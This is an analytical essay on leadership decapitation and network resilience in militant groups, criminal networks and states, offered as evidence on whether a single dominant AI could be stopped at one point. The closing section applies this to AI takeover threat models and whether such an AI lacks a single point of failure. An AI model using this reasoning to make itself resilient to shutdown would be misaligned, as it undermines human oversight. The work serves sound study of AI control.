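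He probably meant t to be a group's age. He treats it that way in his summary for policymakers in International Security and in his advice to strike early in a group's life. His Cox model also measures time from a group's first attack. On the other reading, the formula would not show whether old groups cope better than young ones.

Part of the decline might have nothing to do with succession. Suppose half of all new groups are fragile and half are hardy. Each year, 10% of the fragile groups and 1% of the hardy ones end if they keep their leaders. Losing a leader in the first year permanently raises those figures to 40% and 4%, so removal quadruples the risk for every group at every age. In the first year, the average risk is 22% with a removal and 5.5% without, a ratio of 4. By the sixth year, most of the fragile groups that lost their leaders have ended, leaving mainly hardy ones, while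 many fragile groups remain among those that kept their leaders. The ratio has therefore fallen to 1.6, even though no group has become better at replacing its leader.

### What could make a leader replaceable

Age alone doesn't protect a group, so if older groups do withstand the loss of a leader better, the reason must be something groups tend to acquire as they get older.

Older groups may be less vulnerable because they have outlived their founders. A founder often has a personal hold on members that no successor can inherit, and a young group is more likely to be led by its founder. Price's evidence on this is confusing. In one footnote, he writes that groups with founders still in power are significantly less likely to end than groups without them. In another, citing his doctoral dissertation, he writes that they are 70% more likely to survive but that the difference in mortality is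 not statistically significant. He also found no clear evidence that removing a founder does more damage than removing a later leader. One would expect such a difference if founders were the main reason young groups are vulnerable.

A second possibility is that the founder's appeal passes into ideas and traditions that members can follow without him. Freeman (2014) argues in *A Theory of Terrorist Leadership (and its Consequences for Leadership Targeting)* that leaders may do two jobs, inspiring members and directing operations, and that both tend to depend less on one person as a group grows. New members rarely meet the leader, so the group has to pass on his ideas through texts, symbols and ceremonies. Bin Laden's videos and writings let people act for al-Qaeda without meeting a member. Price himself mentions that long-lived groups such as the Irish Republican Army and Fatah probably have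 traditions that later leaders continue.

In her review of Price's work, Jordan criticizes him for not saying when a group has absorbed its ideology well enough to survive without the person who taught it. She also points out that terrorist leaders can offer members money or a sense of community. A successor who can provide those things has less need to be inspiring.

Groups also add deputies as they grow, because one person can supervise only so many people. In Freeman's account, the leader of a large group can either bureaucratize it or decentralize it, letting lower ranks decide for themselves. A bureaucratized group still has a center that gives orders, but several people run it and none of them is critical. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, has a secretary general, a governing council and separate divisions for fighting, politics and social programs. Some founders refuse to share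 control, however, and their groups can grow old without the leader becoming any easier to replace.

Records also make a leader easier to replace, because a successor can look up who the members are, what they earn and where the weapons are instead of having to learn it all from the dead leader's associates.

Freeman expects removal to do the most damage when a leader performs both jobs and the least when he performs neither. His example of a leader who did both is Shoko Asahara of Aum Shinrikyo, who invented the sect's doctrine, chose the subway lines for its 1995 nerve gas attack in Tokyo, and took part in nearly all its moneymaking schemes. After his arrest that year, what was left of the sect eventually renounced violence. But police also imprisoned the rest of its leadership and had detained 350 members by the end of the year, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to losing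 Asahara.

### A young group that kept losing leaders

Age does not easily explain the resilience of Algeria's Armed Islamic Group (GIA). It formed in September 1992 and had lost three leaders to arrest or death by September 1994. Price's formula gives ratios of around 8 for a group that young. Yet the GIA grew to its greatest strength, perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 militants, in 1996 or 1997.

Freeman's chronology also shows how long the GIA took to find successors. After Moroccan authorities arrested its first leader in May 1993, it had no clear leader until August. The next two replacements took 12 days and 10 days. After rivals killed Djamel Zitouni in July 1996, the group, then at or near the height of its power, had no agreed leader for about five months, until December.

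Freeman's explanation is that the GIA's early leaders did little that the group needed. The GIA began as separate armed bands with no overall direction, and its ideology was a version of Islam that many other people already held. This kind of resilience doesn't depend on having a good deputy. The third premise is that no successor arrives "in time", but how much time a group has depends on how often its members need a decision from the top. A group whose members seldom need one can survive a vacancy of several months, even with terrible succession rules.

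The GIA also shows that leaders can become more important as a group ages. After its rival factions united in 1994, Zitouni and then, from 1997, Antar Zouabri pushed it toward greater extremism. Freeman classes the GIA in this later period as a group whose leaders mattered for both inspiration and operations. He makes a similar point about Gerry Adams in Northern Ireland, a later leader who changed what the Provisional IRA believed about politics and violence. In Price's formula, a leader's importance can only decline steadily as the group ages, so the formula can't describe a group that becomes more dependent on its leader again.

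### The Shining Path lost more than its leader

Abimael Guzmán is the standard example of a leader who left no successor. The usual inference is that the Shining Path fell apart after police captured him on September 12, 1992, because nobody could replace him.

Freeman's account of Guzmán's arrest makes it harder to attribute the Shining Path's decline to the loss of its leader alone. Along with Guzmán, the police took several of his senior lieutenants and a computer with information on 23,430 members. They arrested about 200 members within days, more than 1,000 within weeks and 7,000 within two years. In roughly three months they caught 12 of the 19 members of the central committee, from which a successor might have come. Armed peasant communities were also defeating the group in the countryside. Any of these losses could have crippled the Shining Path even if Guzmán had escaped.

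The computer illustrates the danger Price sees in keeping records. Police dismantled the organization with the help of files that a successor could have used to run it. Components other than the leader can also be irreplaceable, and this organization may have had two irreplaceable components.

Guzmán's absence probably still mattered, although regional commanders were choosing most targets and tactics by 1992. In Freeman's terms, he was important for inspiration but not for daily operations. His successor, Óscar Ramírez Durand, never acquired the same standing. When Guzmán called for peace from prison, more than 3,000 members surrendered, and the organization split between those who supported a deal and those who followed Ramírez. If the group had successfully turned Guzmán's authority into rules, it would have had some way to decide whether his orders from prison were still binding.

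Guzmán's call for peace also makes this an imperfect example of a group losing its leader, because he, like Öcalan, continued to influence members after his capture. If police had killed him, the group would have faced the same succession problem, but without a founder telling it to stop fighting.

### Hamas and its five military commanders

Hamas has replaced its leaders far more often. On December 6, 2026, an Israeli air strike killed Nafiz Sobahe, the commander of its military wing, the Qassam Brigades. He was the fifth holder of that post to die since the war began in October 2023, according to Al-Monitor's *Israel kills Hamas military chief in Gaza* (2026). The hospital that received the dead said the strike killed six people, including two children.

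Hamas had replaced its military chiefs in Gaza quickly. Israel killed Izz al-Din al-Haddad in May 2026 and then his successor, Mohammed Odeh, days after Odeh took over. Sobahe took over by the end of the month and held the job for about six months. He was also experienced. Xinhua's *Israel says it killed Hamas military chief in Gaza* (2026) reports that he had run the group's military intelligence and served as deputy commander of its Gaza City Brigade. It also cites an Israeli broadcaster's report that Hamas had kept his appointment secret because of what had happened to his four predecessors.

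Secrecy protects a new commander, but it also makes it harder for him to give orders and settle disputes, because he can't let many people know that he is in charge. Having someone in the post is therefore weak evidence that he can do everything the previous commander did.

The evidence on Hamas's condition is mixed. In May, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the killings had weakened the group without much effect on the conflict, and that it still controlled nearly half of Gaza. In August, Crissy and Halabi (2026) wrote in *Hamas survived Israel’s military assault* that it had lost much of its leadership and military strength but continued to recruit, pay salaries and collect taxes. In September, Ettinger and Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *‘Hamas has been defeated’* that the Israeli army's chief of staff called Hamas a defeated organization that no longer responded effectively to strikes,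 while Military Intelligence warned that it was recruiting and restoring its rule. Both assessments could be accurate, since an organization may be unable to fight a war but still able to recruit and govern.

Hamas is also nearly forty years old, so its survival fits the age effect. For a group aged 38, however, the formula gives a ratio of about 0.55, which would mean that killing the leader makes the group much less likely to end. Price doesn't claim this, and the result mainly shows that the formula shouldn't be applied to ages well beyond thirty.

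Hamas's survival does not show that succession saved it. Besides killing its leaders, Israel has fought a ground war, occupied territory and killed many ordinary members, and Hamas has survived all of this. The popular support and social institutions that Jordan emphasizes might explain its survival even if its new commanders had been poor replacements for the old ones.

A replacement can be more effective than the leader he succeeds. Israel killed the Hezbollah leader Abbas Musawi in 1992. His successor, Hassan Nasrallah, built the movement into the most powerful armed group in the region and fought Israel to a stalemate in 2006. Israel killed Nasrallah and nearly all his deputies in 2024, but the Associated Press notes that Hezbollah resumed missile and drone attacks within days of the start of the 2026 war with Iran. A government that removes a leader is in effect replacing him with someone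 from the group's next rank, often without knowing much about the candidates.

### When losses outrun replacements

Letters captured in bin Laden's compound at Abbottabad show that an organization can be good at replacing people and still run out of them. *Were Drone Strikes Effective?* examines more than 400 documents from the compound, including over 250 letters to, from or between senior al-Qaeda figures.

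In the early years of the American drone campaign in Pakistan, which began in 2004, al-Qaeda mostly coped with the loss of its leaders. A strike in January 2008 killed Abu Layth al-Libi, who helped manage the group's operations in Afghanistan, along with his deputy. Al-Qaeda had a clear plan of succession, and another Libyan eventually took charge. When a strike killed the group's explosives expert that July, people he had trained continued teaching. Jordan's theory of bureaucratic resilience predicts this continuity.

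The exception was the branch that planned attacks in the West. Its new head in 2008, Abu Saleh al-Somali, told his superiors that he was not competent. Bin Laden came to agree, and in 2009 he asked Atiyah Abd al-Rahman to find someone else. Rahman replied that strikes had killed the two men who might have done the job and that the remaining candidate was flawed. After Somali died in a strike that December, al-Qaeda considered a better-qualified man, Younis al-Mauritani. But Rahman and a colleague wanted to keep him on the committee for religious law, which had just lost a member.

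By mid-2010 the shortage had spread. In one letter Rahman reported the deaths of ten people and named no replacements. He eventually took on responsibility for attacks abroad himself, although he already felt overworked. A plan to move bin Laden's son Hamzah out of the border region stalled because three of the men arranging it died one after another. In November Rahman complained of a severe shortage of trained people.

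A simple calculation shows why the trouble came late. Suppose a group has 12 people qualified for senior posts and trains 4 more each year. If it loses 3 a year, its reserve grows and it can replace them indefinitely. If it loses 8 a year, the reserve shrinks by 4 a year and runs out after three years. For the first two years, someone qualified is available for every vacancy, so an observer would conclude that the strikes were achieving nothing. The study similarly concludes that al-Qaeda's difficulties worsened as the strikes became more frequent after 2007.

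The same reasoning applies to Hamas. Sobahe was an experienced officer, which suggests that Hamas still had some experienced replacements in May 2026. But the Associated Press reported that Israel had by then killed nearly all the planners of the October 2023 attack, and a list of five commanders can't show how many equally capable people remain.

Al-Qaeda's letters are limited evidence, because people explaining failures to their boss have reason to exaggerate the obstacles, and because the collection ends in May 2011. The shortage also wasn't total. When the group's head of operations in Pakistan died in 2010, his cousin took over and reportedly did the job better, and Rahman could still name 14 people who might suit future leadership posts in the same month that he complained about the shortage. Perhaps he had plenty of promising people but few who were ready. Wearing down the reserve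 took years of repeated strikes, and al-Qaeda was still operating at the end of them, whereas the argument about AI concerns a single blow that is supposed to stop everything.

### Removing middle-ranking leaders

Many of the people whose deaths troubled al-Qaeda most were specialists and middle managers, whom Price and Johnston leave out of their data. The leader of such a group is not necessarily the hardest member to replace, since a leader may have an obvious deputy while a forger or a smuggler with the right contacts may have none.

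Israel has been killing leaders at this level in Gaza as well. Xinhua's *Hamas confirms killing of senior military commander in Israeli airstrike* (2026) reports the death in November of Samir Abu Younis, who had joined in 1991, commanded the Rafah Brigade and sat on the Qassam Brigades' military council. *Israel kills senior Hamas commander in Gaza* (Liebermann and Dahman, 2026) reports that Israel had killed his predecessor two months earlier. Hamas had evidently found someone senior to take over, but it cannot give a new commander 35 years of experience through training.

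Middle-ranking leaders also keep fighters in order. *Targeting Quality or Quantity?* (Mines, Milton and Jadoon, 2022) argues that top leaders delegate operations to lower-ranking ones for safety, so the lower-ranking leaders supervise the fighters. Removing them should therefore be more likely to cause a loss of control and a rise in indiscriminate violence than removing the top leader. The study uses weekly data on attacks by the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan, and on its losses of leaders at several levels, across 72 districts from 2015 to 2019.

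Their argument extends Rigterink's theory about loss of control. If a leader in hiding has already handed control of his fighters to others, his death should change less than theirs would. The same would be true of a group whose head issues general guidance while a layer of commanders decides what to attack, which is how Freeman describes the Shining Path by 1992.

The effect of a leader's rank may also depend on the outcome being measured. Jordan found that removing the top leader was more likely to stop a group's activity than removing someone just below. This is compatible with the finding that losing local commanders leads to more indiscriminate attacks, which concerns how a group behaves if it survives. A government that kills middle-ranking leaders to reduce the number of possible successors, as the United States did in Pakistan, may have to accept worse discipline among the remaining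 fighters.

### Iran and Venezuela

States have the most developed rules of succession, and two of them lost their leaders in early 2026.

Ali Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader, died on February 28 in the opening strikes of the war on Iran, which also killed other top political and military officials. Under Iran's constitution, a body of clerics chooses a new Supreme Leader, and a temporary council serves until they decide. Iran had replaced a Supreme Leader once before, after Ruhollah Khomeini died in 1989. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded his father. The office and the system of clerical rule survived, even though the attackers had killed many senior officials along with the Supreme Leader.

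The people in power changed, and perhaps their willingness to compromise did too. The Associated Press reported in May that observers saw Mojtaba Khamenei as even less compromising than his father. Yossi Kuperwasser, a former head of research in Israeli military intelligence, said Iran had undergone a "change in regime" rather than regime change, because different people were now in charge.

American forces captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro on January 3 and took him to the United States for trial. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president within days, and Maduro's party and the military commanders stayed in place. The change was mostly in policy, as the new government began cooperating with Washington on oil sales and opened the oil industry further to private companies.

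The third premise fails in both cases, because a successor took over and the state went on working. Venezuela's new leader was more accommodating toward the United States than Maduro, while Iran's was reportedly less accommodating than his father. Two cases aren't enough to explain the difference. Rodríguez knew when she took office that American forces could seize a president in his own capital, which might have made her more cautious, but Mojtaba Khamenei had at least as much reason to fear an attack and apparently responded differently. Iran was also at war when he took over, and concessions may look more like surrender when a country is under attack.

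Succession rules provide a new leader and influence what kind of person that is. Under Venezuela's rules, the presidency went to someone already in Maduro's government, and in Iran, clerics chose the dead leader's son. In both countries, the attacker could end up better or worse off without the state collapsing. A quick, orderly succession may even help an attacker who wants a different policy, because it leaves someone in charge who can make concessions and get officials to carry them out.

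## Whether networks survive attacks that break hierarchies

Iran and Venezuela each carried on under a successor, so a hierarchy can survive the loss of its leader. Many people who study terrorism and organized crime still expect networks to be harder to destroy, because a network has no leader to lose. But the connections between an organization's members can by themselves determine how much damage one loss does, regardless of who gives the orders.

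### Eleven members, five arrangements

Suppose an organization has eleven members, and two members can work together only if a chain of links connects them. In a star, one central member has a link to each of the other ten, who have no links to one another. If police arrest the central member, no two of the others can work together. In a ring, each member has links to two neighbors. If police arrest any one member, the other ten still form a chain, so they can all continue to work together.

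But messages have to travel farther in the ring than in the star. Eleven members make 55 pairs. In the star, 10 pairs have a direct link and the other 45 are two links apart, so the average distance is (10 × 1 + 45 × 2)/55, or about 1.8 links. In the ring, each member has two others at every distance from one to five, so the average is 3.0. Messages in the ring therefore take longer to arrive and pass through more people who could garble them or inform on the sender.

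Linking one of the ten to everyone else gives the star a deputy. If police arrest the head, the deputy still connects the other nine. The organization is as hierarchical as before, since one person still gives the orders, but no single arrest can break it up. An organization can therefore be hierarchical without being fragile, so the first premise of the argument about AI, that a centralized organization depends on its head, is not always true.

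The table adds a chain, in which the members are linked in a line, and a fully linked group, in which everyone knows everyone. It assumes an attacker who knows the layout and picks the most damaging targets.

| Arrangement | Links | Average distance | Largest connected group after one loss | After two losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 10 | 4.0 | 5 | 3 |
| Star | 10 | 1.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Ring | 11 | 3.0 | 10 | 5 |
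| Star with a deputy | 19 | 1.7 | 10 | 1 |
| Fully linked | 55 | 1.0 | 10 | 9 |

A deputy keeps the group connected if police arrest only the head. If they arrest both, the other nine members are isolated, whereas a ring that loses two members at worst breaks into groups of four and five. The fully linked group stays connected no matter which members it loses, but every member could name the other ten under interrogation, so it is a poor choice for a secret organization. Being linked to the other members also doesn't give the deputy authority over them, and he can succeed the head only if they accept him.

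Calling an organization a network doesn't specify which of these shapes it has. In *Assessing the Dangers of Illicit Networks*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones (2008) define a network as a group whose members deal with one another repeatedly but have no authority that can settle their disputes. By that definition, a star is a network if the person at the center only passes things along, and a hierarchy if that person gives orders. They report that terrorist and criminal networks tend to be chains or stars, the two arrangements in the table that a single arrest can break up.

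### Attacks on the best-connected members

Larger networks are less regular than these. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási tested how much damage such networks can take. They generated two kinds on a computer, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. A node can stand for a person, a machine or any other part of a network.

In a random network, links join nodes by chance, so most nodes have about four. In a scale-free network, a few nodes have far more links than the rest. The simulation builds one by adding a node at a time and attaching it to existing nodes. The chance that it attaches to node *i* is

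Π<sub>i</sub> = k<sub>i</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> k<sub>j</sub>,

where k<sub>i</sub> is the number of links that node *i* already has and the sum covers every node. A node with 20 links is ten times as likely to gain another as a node with two, so nodes that get ahead early grow into hubs. In a small illustration with 130 nodes, the five best-connected nodes had direct links to more than 60% of the scale-free network but only 27% of the random one.

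Albert and his co-authors then removed nodes, either at random, as accidents would, or starting with the most connected, as an informed attacker would. Removing 5% of the nodes at random did not change the average distance between the remaining nodes in the scale-free network, but removing the most connected 5% doubled it. After targeted removal of about 18% of its nodes, the scale-free network broke into small pieces. The random network has no hubs, so the order of removal made little difference.

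The article reports that the random network falls apart once 28% of its nodes have failed at random, but this figure is too low. Removing a random share *f* of the nodes leaves the survivors with an average of 4(1 − *f*) links each, and a random network keeps a large connected cluster as long as that average is above 1. The cluster should therefore last until *f* reaches 75%. Random networks withstand random failures better than the article suggests, though a network with hubs is still vulnerable to attackers who can identify them.

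The same thing happened on a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes. Removing 2.5% of the nodes at random had no effect on the average distance between them, while removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it. Removing about 3%, again starting with the best-connected, broke the map into fragments. Since nobody commands the Internet from the top, this suggests that a system without a head can still have weak points. But 3% of the map is about 186 nodes, whereas a star network of any size breaks when its center is removed. An attacker would need a coordinated campaign, rather than a single strike, to break a network like the Internet.

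### Whether an attacker can find the hubs

These simulations assume that the attacker has a complete map of the network, which police rarely have. According to Lambiotte (2025), surveillance of large criminal networks such as the Sicilian Mafia often misses critical communications, and in smaller ones corruption or poor judgment can lead investigators to overlook or lose intelligence. Police who can't tell which members are hubs will mostly arrest ordinary members, because there are more of them, and a network with hubs withstands such arrests well.

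A child pornography network on the dark web seems to have held together when the Brazilian Federal Police raided it between 2014 and 2016. *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation on the dark web* (da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues, 2020) used the police data to reconstruct who took part in which discussions. Only 7.4% of the forum's users shared relevant content, and the arrests damaged this core about as much as removing members at random would have. Better targeting would have helped, but even police who knew every connection would have had to remove around 60% of the core to disconnect it completely.

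Another network that the same police force recorded looks far more fragile. *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability of the Brazilian Federal Police criminal intelligence network* estimates that removing about 2% of its people would disrupt it. Few people connect the network's separate communities, and those who do may be accountants, lawyers or money changers who serve several groups. Both are criminal networks in the same country, yet the share an attacker must remove differs by a factor of about thirty. Some of that gap comes from different measures of disruption, but knowing that an organization is a network is not enough to predict how many losses it can take.

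Hubs may not be the best targets for an attacker with limited reach. Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, built a simulation from 16,847 drug deals among 7,295 users of a darknet market. Removing structurally important users worked when the attack was large. When the attack could reach only a small part of the market, removing many weakly connected users, or flooding the market with misleading signals, put off more buyers. A market depends on its customers' trust, so an attack can succeed by frightening them even if it leaves every hub in place.

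### Networks that rearrange themselves

A map drawn on one day also leaves out what the members do next. The article on the Brazilian police records notes that an attack may lead criminals to form new links, which can leave the network stronger than before. It uses τ for the time a network takes to settle after an attack. Police can rely on the map only if they strike again before τ has passed, because after that they face a new network. The third premise of the argument about AI, that no successor takes over in time, contains the same condition.

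Kathleen Carley, Ju-Sung Lee and David Krackhardt (2002) simulated this kind of recovery. Each member in their model has some knowledge and tasks. Members seek out people who resemble them or who know something they need, and what they learn from each contact changes whom they approach next. The leader is whoever carries the heaviest load of people to deal with, information to handle and work to do. This isn't always the member with the most links, so an attacker who looks only at who talks to whom may pick the wrong target.

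In a simulation by Carley and her co-authors, removing the leader of an example hierarchy split the network into two parts and produced two rival leaders. The network later reunited under one of the members. In their decentralized example, a new leader appeared close to the old one's position, and several leaders emerged later, which could eventually lead to factions. Removing the best-connected member instead of the leader did less damage to either network's performance. They conclude that an attacker may have to remove several members of a decentralized network at once to do as much harm as one removal does to a hierarchy.

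These illustrative runs show that a hierarchy could re-form without a deputy or any rule of succession, provided the survivors can still find and learn from one another. The hierarchy in the model is harmed more by losing its leader and is vulnerable for a while, but it survives. The runs can't show how often real organizations recover, because the model's members are designed to be able to adapt.

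Public Safety Canada's *Criminal Network Disruption* (2016) reports that Duijn and co-authors (2014) combined four years of Dutch police intelligence with arrest records to map a real network of cannabis growers in the Netherlands. Growing cannabis illegally takes a series of jobs. Many people could fill some of them, but coordinators, owners of the shops that supply growers, and specialists such as those who tamper with the electricity supply were harder to replace.

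The researchers simulated five strategies against this network. Two removed people in influential positions, two removed people with valuable skills, and one removed people at random. They also tried three rules for how the remaining members might fill the gaps. None of the strategies broke the network, and in some cases it became more efficient. They attribute this to the growers never having needed to organize themselves well until the attacks forced them to. A recently formed network was easier to disrupt, which resembles Price's finding about young terrorist groups.

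Reorganizing makes a criminal network more efficient, but it also makes its members more visible to the police, who can watch the replacements and choose later targets better. Duijn and his co-authors therefore recommend consistent, long-term pressure. Their result is strong evidence against a single strike, but not against a campaign. It comes from simulated attacks on a map of a real network, so the realism of the recovery depends on the three rules used to simulate it.

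University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025) reports on a later study that also used Dutch police intelligence and computer models. Arresting key people, or persuading them to leave crime, could fragment a network, but the fragments tended to regroup into smaller and more organized groups. It is hard to say whether such a network has survived, because a researcher who follows the original organization by name might record its end while its members carry on with the same business.

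Survivors often find replacements among people they already know. *Disrupting resilient criminal networks through data analysis*, which examines the Sicilian Mafia, explains that criminal ties often grow out of kinship and other existing relationships. These close ties may also make a network easier to break. According to *Explainable multi-agent learning for adaptive terrorist network disruption*, comparative studies have found that networks based on personal contact, such as those of the Mafia, break more easily under targeted attack than decentralized or ideological ones, but often recover faster.

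Police pressure can also push a network toward a safer structure. Berlusconi (2021) analyzed wiretapped calls within a criminal network after police had targeted it. The members kept working together but communicated less and relied more on go-betweens. The network had moved some way from the star toward the ring, and presumably lost some flexibility. Manzi and Calderoni describe this as a basic trade-off for drug traffickers. Sharing information helps them coordinate but exposes them, so keeping people apart makes them safer but less flexible.

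### The dispute over illicit networks

By 2008, scholars of international relations largely agreed that networks had an advantage over states. Well-known works in this tradition include *Networks and Netwars* (2001), edited by John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, and Marc Sageman's *Understanding Terror Networks* (2004). Groups other than terrorists also organize as networks. A National Academies volume mentions Greenpeace, the Zapatista rebels in Mexico and the campaign to ban landmines alongside al-Qaeda.

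As Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones summarize the case for networks, separate cells can't betray one another, and if several can do the same job, the others take over when one is gone. Information can reach the people who need it without waiting for headquarters. A network can also grow by linking with another group and drop a link that brings no benefit. Colombian drug traffickers responded to police crackdowns by moving their crops and laboratories and opening new routes. Some writers concluded that only a network could fight a network, and that states should reorganize accordingly.

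Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones answer that a network can't have all these advantages at once. Cells that stay apart for safety can't share what they know. Recruiting strangers makes a network bigger but brings in people nobody can vouch for, so most secret networks recruit among friends and relatives. In Sageman's own sample of mujahideen, at least 75% already had such a tie, and relying on these ties limits how fast a network can grow.

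Their best example of poor coordination is the Quebec Liberation Front, a loose collection of separatist cells. In October 1970 one cell kidnapped a British diplomat, and another, apparently unaware of the plan, kidnapped Quebec's labor minister, Pierre Laporte. The first cell announced that the movement would free both men if the government met two of its demands, but the cell holding Laporte insisted on all of them. The cells disagreed because no one could decide on a single set of terms, not because they were feuding. Laporte died, and the movement lost its popular support.

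Networks may also be slow to learn. In the early 1880s the Berlin police had thoroughly infiltrated the German anarchists, and kept catching the couriers who smuggled their banned newspaper, *Freiheit*, into the country. Viktor Dave, an anarchist in London, proposed giving the job to a small group of trusted people. Rival leaders on the continent thought a single distribution center would be an easier target. Both sides had a point, but nobody had the authority to choose, so the arrests continued. In Montreal, police gathering evidence against a drug-importing network seized its shipments for two years but left the traffickers free. The traffickers blamed one another and took greater risks to make up their losses instead of working out how the police kept finding the drugs.

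Loose control can make infiltration easier too. Local leaders in some Italian left-wing groups in the 1970s could admit whole bands of supporters without a background check, and the state exploited this. The Red Brigades responded by becoming more hierarchical. In West Germany, left-wing terrorists tended to organize hierarchically and rarely betrayed their comrades under interrogation. By contrast, police routinely infiltrated the scattered right-wing networks, and captured members often talked.

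These cases make it hard to believe that networks are generally superior, but they don't establish that hierarchies are. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones chose prominent networks because they reasoned that if the form has advantages, successful examples should display them. They did not count how often comparable hierarchies fail in the same ways. The more hierarchical Red Brigades lasted until captured leaders gave the authorities the information they needed to dismantle the group. The German left-wing groups were concentrated in universities, where members met face to face, so their loyalty may have come from friendship as much as from their chain of command.

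Their comparison of two other groups has a similar weakness. They contrast the Basque group ETA, which began as a loose movement and was prone to quarrels, with the Shining Path, whose hierarchy under Abimael Guzmán kept it united. But ETA outlasted the loss of many leaders, and the Shining Path split after Guzmán's arrest. A structure that prevents quarrels under a leader may make them worse once he is gone.

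### Surviving and remaining dangerous

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones accept that a network structure makes survival easier, but they argue that it makes "concerted action" harder. Their main evidence is al-Qaeda. In the 1990s its core was a tight hierarchy, with bin Laden at the top, a consultative council and a set of committees. This leadership closely managed the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa and the attacks of September 11. The loss of Afghanistan as a base in 2001 scattered the organization, and local cells began acting without approval.

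The results were often amateurish. Zuhair al-Tubaiti, whom al-Qaeda had rejected for a suicide mission, planned his own attack on American naval vessels in the Strait of Gibraltar. Moroccan authorities arrested him, and he gave away sensitive information about the wider organization. Only one member of the cell that bombed trains in Madrid in March 2004 had attended a training camp or had experience of terrorism. Three of the cell's thirteen bombs failed to explode, and one of these led police to the bombers within days. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones suggest that forcing al-Qaeda to become more of a network may have done a lot to reduce the threat.

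In 2001, however, al-Qaeda not only became less centralized but also lost its camps and the protection of a government. A strict hierarchy that lost its territory might have struggled just as much, so structure alone can't explain the decline in complex attacks. Observers also disagreed about how decentralized al-Qaeda had become. Sageman argued that it no longer existed as an organization, while the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman thought its leaders on the Afghan-Pakistani border were still planning and directing operations. If Hoffman was right, al-Qaeda in those years is a poor example of a network.

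The Madrid bombers were careless, but they killed more than 190 people. Whether a network remains dangerous depends on how much coordination the harm requires. A dozen people with explosives can bomb a train without orders from anyone. Taking over a country, or hijacking four planes on the same morning, requires planners who can tell others what to do and what not to do.

Jemaah Islamiyah, a militant group in Southeast Asia, became less united and more violent after its founder, Abdullah Sungkar, died in 1999. Sungkar had run it from the top and allowed no rivals. After his death it split, and a militant minority carried out a series of attacks between 2000 and 2005 that the more moderate majority did not support. A cell of about twelve people planned and carried out the 2002 Bali bombings on its own initiative. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones treat the split as evidence that networks are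 weak, and the group did lose its ability to act as one. But the loss of central control was also disastrous for the people it attacked, as Rigterink's theory would predict.

Movements without a visible leader can also coordinate better than these cases suggest. In June 2024, protests in Kenya forced President William Ruto to withdraw a bill that would have raised taxes. Two of the organizers, Kinuthia Ndung'u and Wanjira Wanjiru, write in *What “Leaderless” Actually Means* (Journal of Democracy, 2026) that the uprising had leaders but deliberately offered no single one whom the government could claim to deal with. This kept the state from using some of its usual methods, such as buying off leaders or making private deals with a few of them. Organizers debated strategy in live audio discussions on X and used WhatsApp and Telegram to change routes as the police moved.

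The Kenyan movement could work more openly than a terrorist cell can, which spared it much of the trade-off between security and communication. Individuals were still vulnerable, and prominent organizers were among those abducted. The movement's aim, to stop one bill, was simple enough for everyone to understand without instructions. Ndung'u and Wanjiru are less sure that the same methods can protect what a movement has won, and a new finance bill passed in 2025.

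### How researchers have measured structure

Studies of what happens after a leader's death rarely measure how the group was organized. Price's only measure is whether a group had one leader or several, which doesn't distinguish a star network from one with a deputy, since both have one leader. So his finding of no effect doesn't show that structure is unimportant. The indirect measures in Jordan's 2009 study have a similar problem, because a large, old group could still be a collection of loosely linked cells.

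A 2020 study in the journal *International Interactions* found that "well-networked" terrorist organizations withstand the loss of a leader better than others. Its key variable, "Allies' Ties", measures a group's position in a wider web of alliances, not the ties between its members. A rigid hierarchy with well-connected allies would therefore score higher than a leaderless movement with no allies. The finding fits Price's evidence that allies help a group last, but it is not evidence on whether networks outlive hierarchies.

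Even as evidence about allies, the result is somewhat fragile. When the researchers used a Cox model like Price's, the combined effect of allies and decapitation fell just short of statistical significance, though it was significant again when they left out the variables for region. Dropping al-Qaeda, which had by far the most connected allies, from the data made no difference. Blair, Horowitz and Potter found that removing a leader puts alliances at risk, so a group may also lose the allies that would help it survive.

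The LEADIR dataset comes closer, because it records how each group is organized internally. *Leadership of the Extreme and Dangerous for Innovative Results*, a summary by START, the research center that publishes the data, reports that groups with more complex organizations carried out more attacks on well-protected targets and more attacks that were highly successful. Groups whose members wore uniforms to mark rank and length of service killed more people. START interprets uniforms as a sign that a group has fixed rules and roles.

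These results fit Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones's view that organization helps a group carry out difficult attacks, but they concern how much damage groups did, not whether they survived the loss of a leader. Group size was related to every measure of attacks that START examined. Larger groups probably tend to have more complex organizations and more reason to mark rank, so size may explain part of the apparent effect of structure.

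Data on links between people have a different limitation. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research institute at West Point, found that 98% of the criminals and terrorists it examined around the world belonged to a single connected network of 2,700 people and 15,000 relationships. It warns against thinking of this network as one organization. Most of the people in it presumably had no common purpose, and nobody could have ordered them all to do anything. Researchers who count only connections may find a vast network that would be almost impossible to break up but can't act as a unit.

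LEADIR also contains direct evidence on the first premise. About 79% of the leaders in the data influenced operations, such as raising funds or buying weapons, and 44% influenced strategy, such as setting goals. About 34% did both, which leaves about 11% who did neither. More than half had no recorded influence on strategy. Some of these leaders may have mattered in other ways, such as by inspiring members, and secret groups hide much of what their leaders do. But having a leader is weaker evidence that an organization depends on that person than the premise assumes.

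## Whether a single dominant AI could be stopped at one point

Many militant groups seem able to survive the loss of their leaders, and a dominant AI may also be able to survive the loss of its head. Whether one blow could stop it depends on whether an attacker can find and reach the head, whether the rest would stop because no successor took over in time, and whether a unipolar AI is centralized in the relevant sense. Nobody has observed a dominant AI, so the evidence consists of arguments about what software can do and a few incidents involving much weaker systems.

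### Four meanings of "centralized"

People who call an AI centralized may mean that it has one set of goals, one decision-making process, one physical location, or one irreplaceable component. Only the last is a single point of failure. A militant group built around one man has all four, because his aims, judgment and body are in the same place and nobody can stand in for him, but software can have some of these features without the others.

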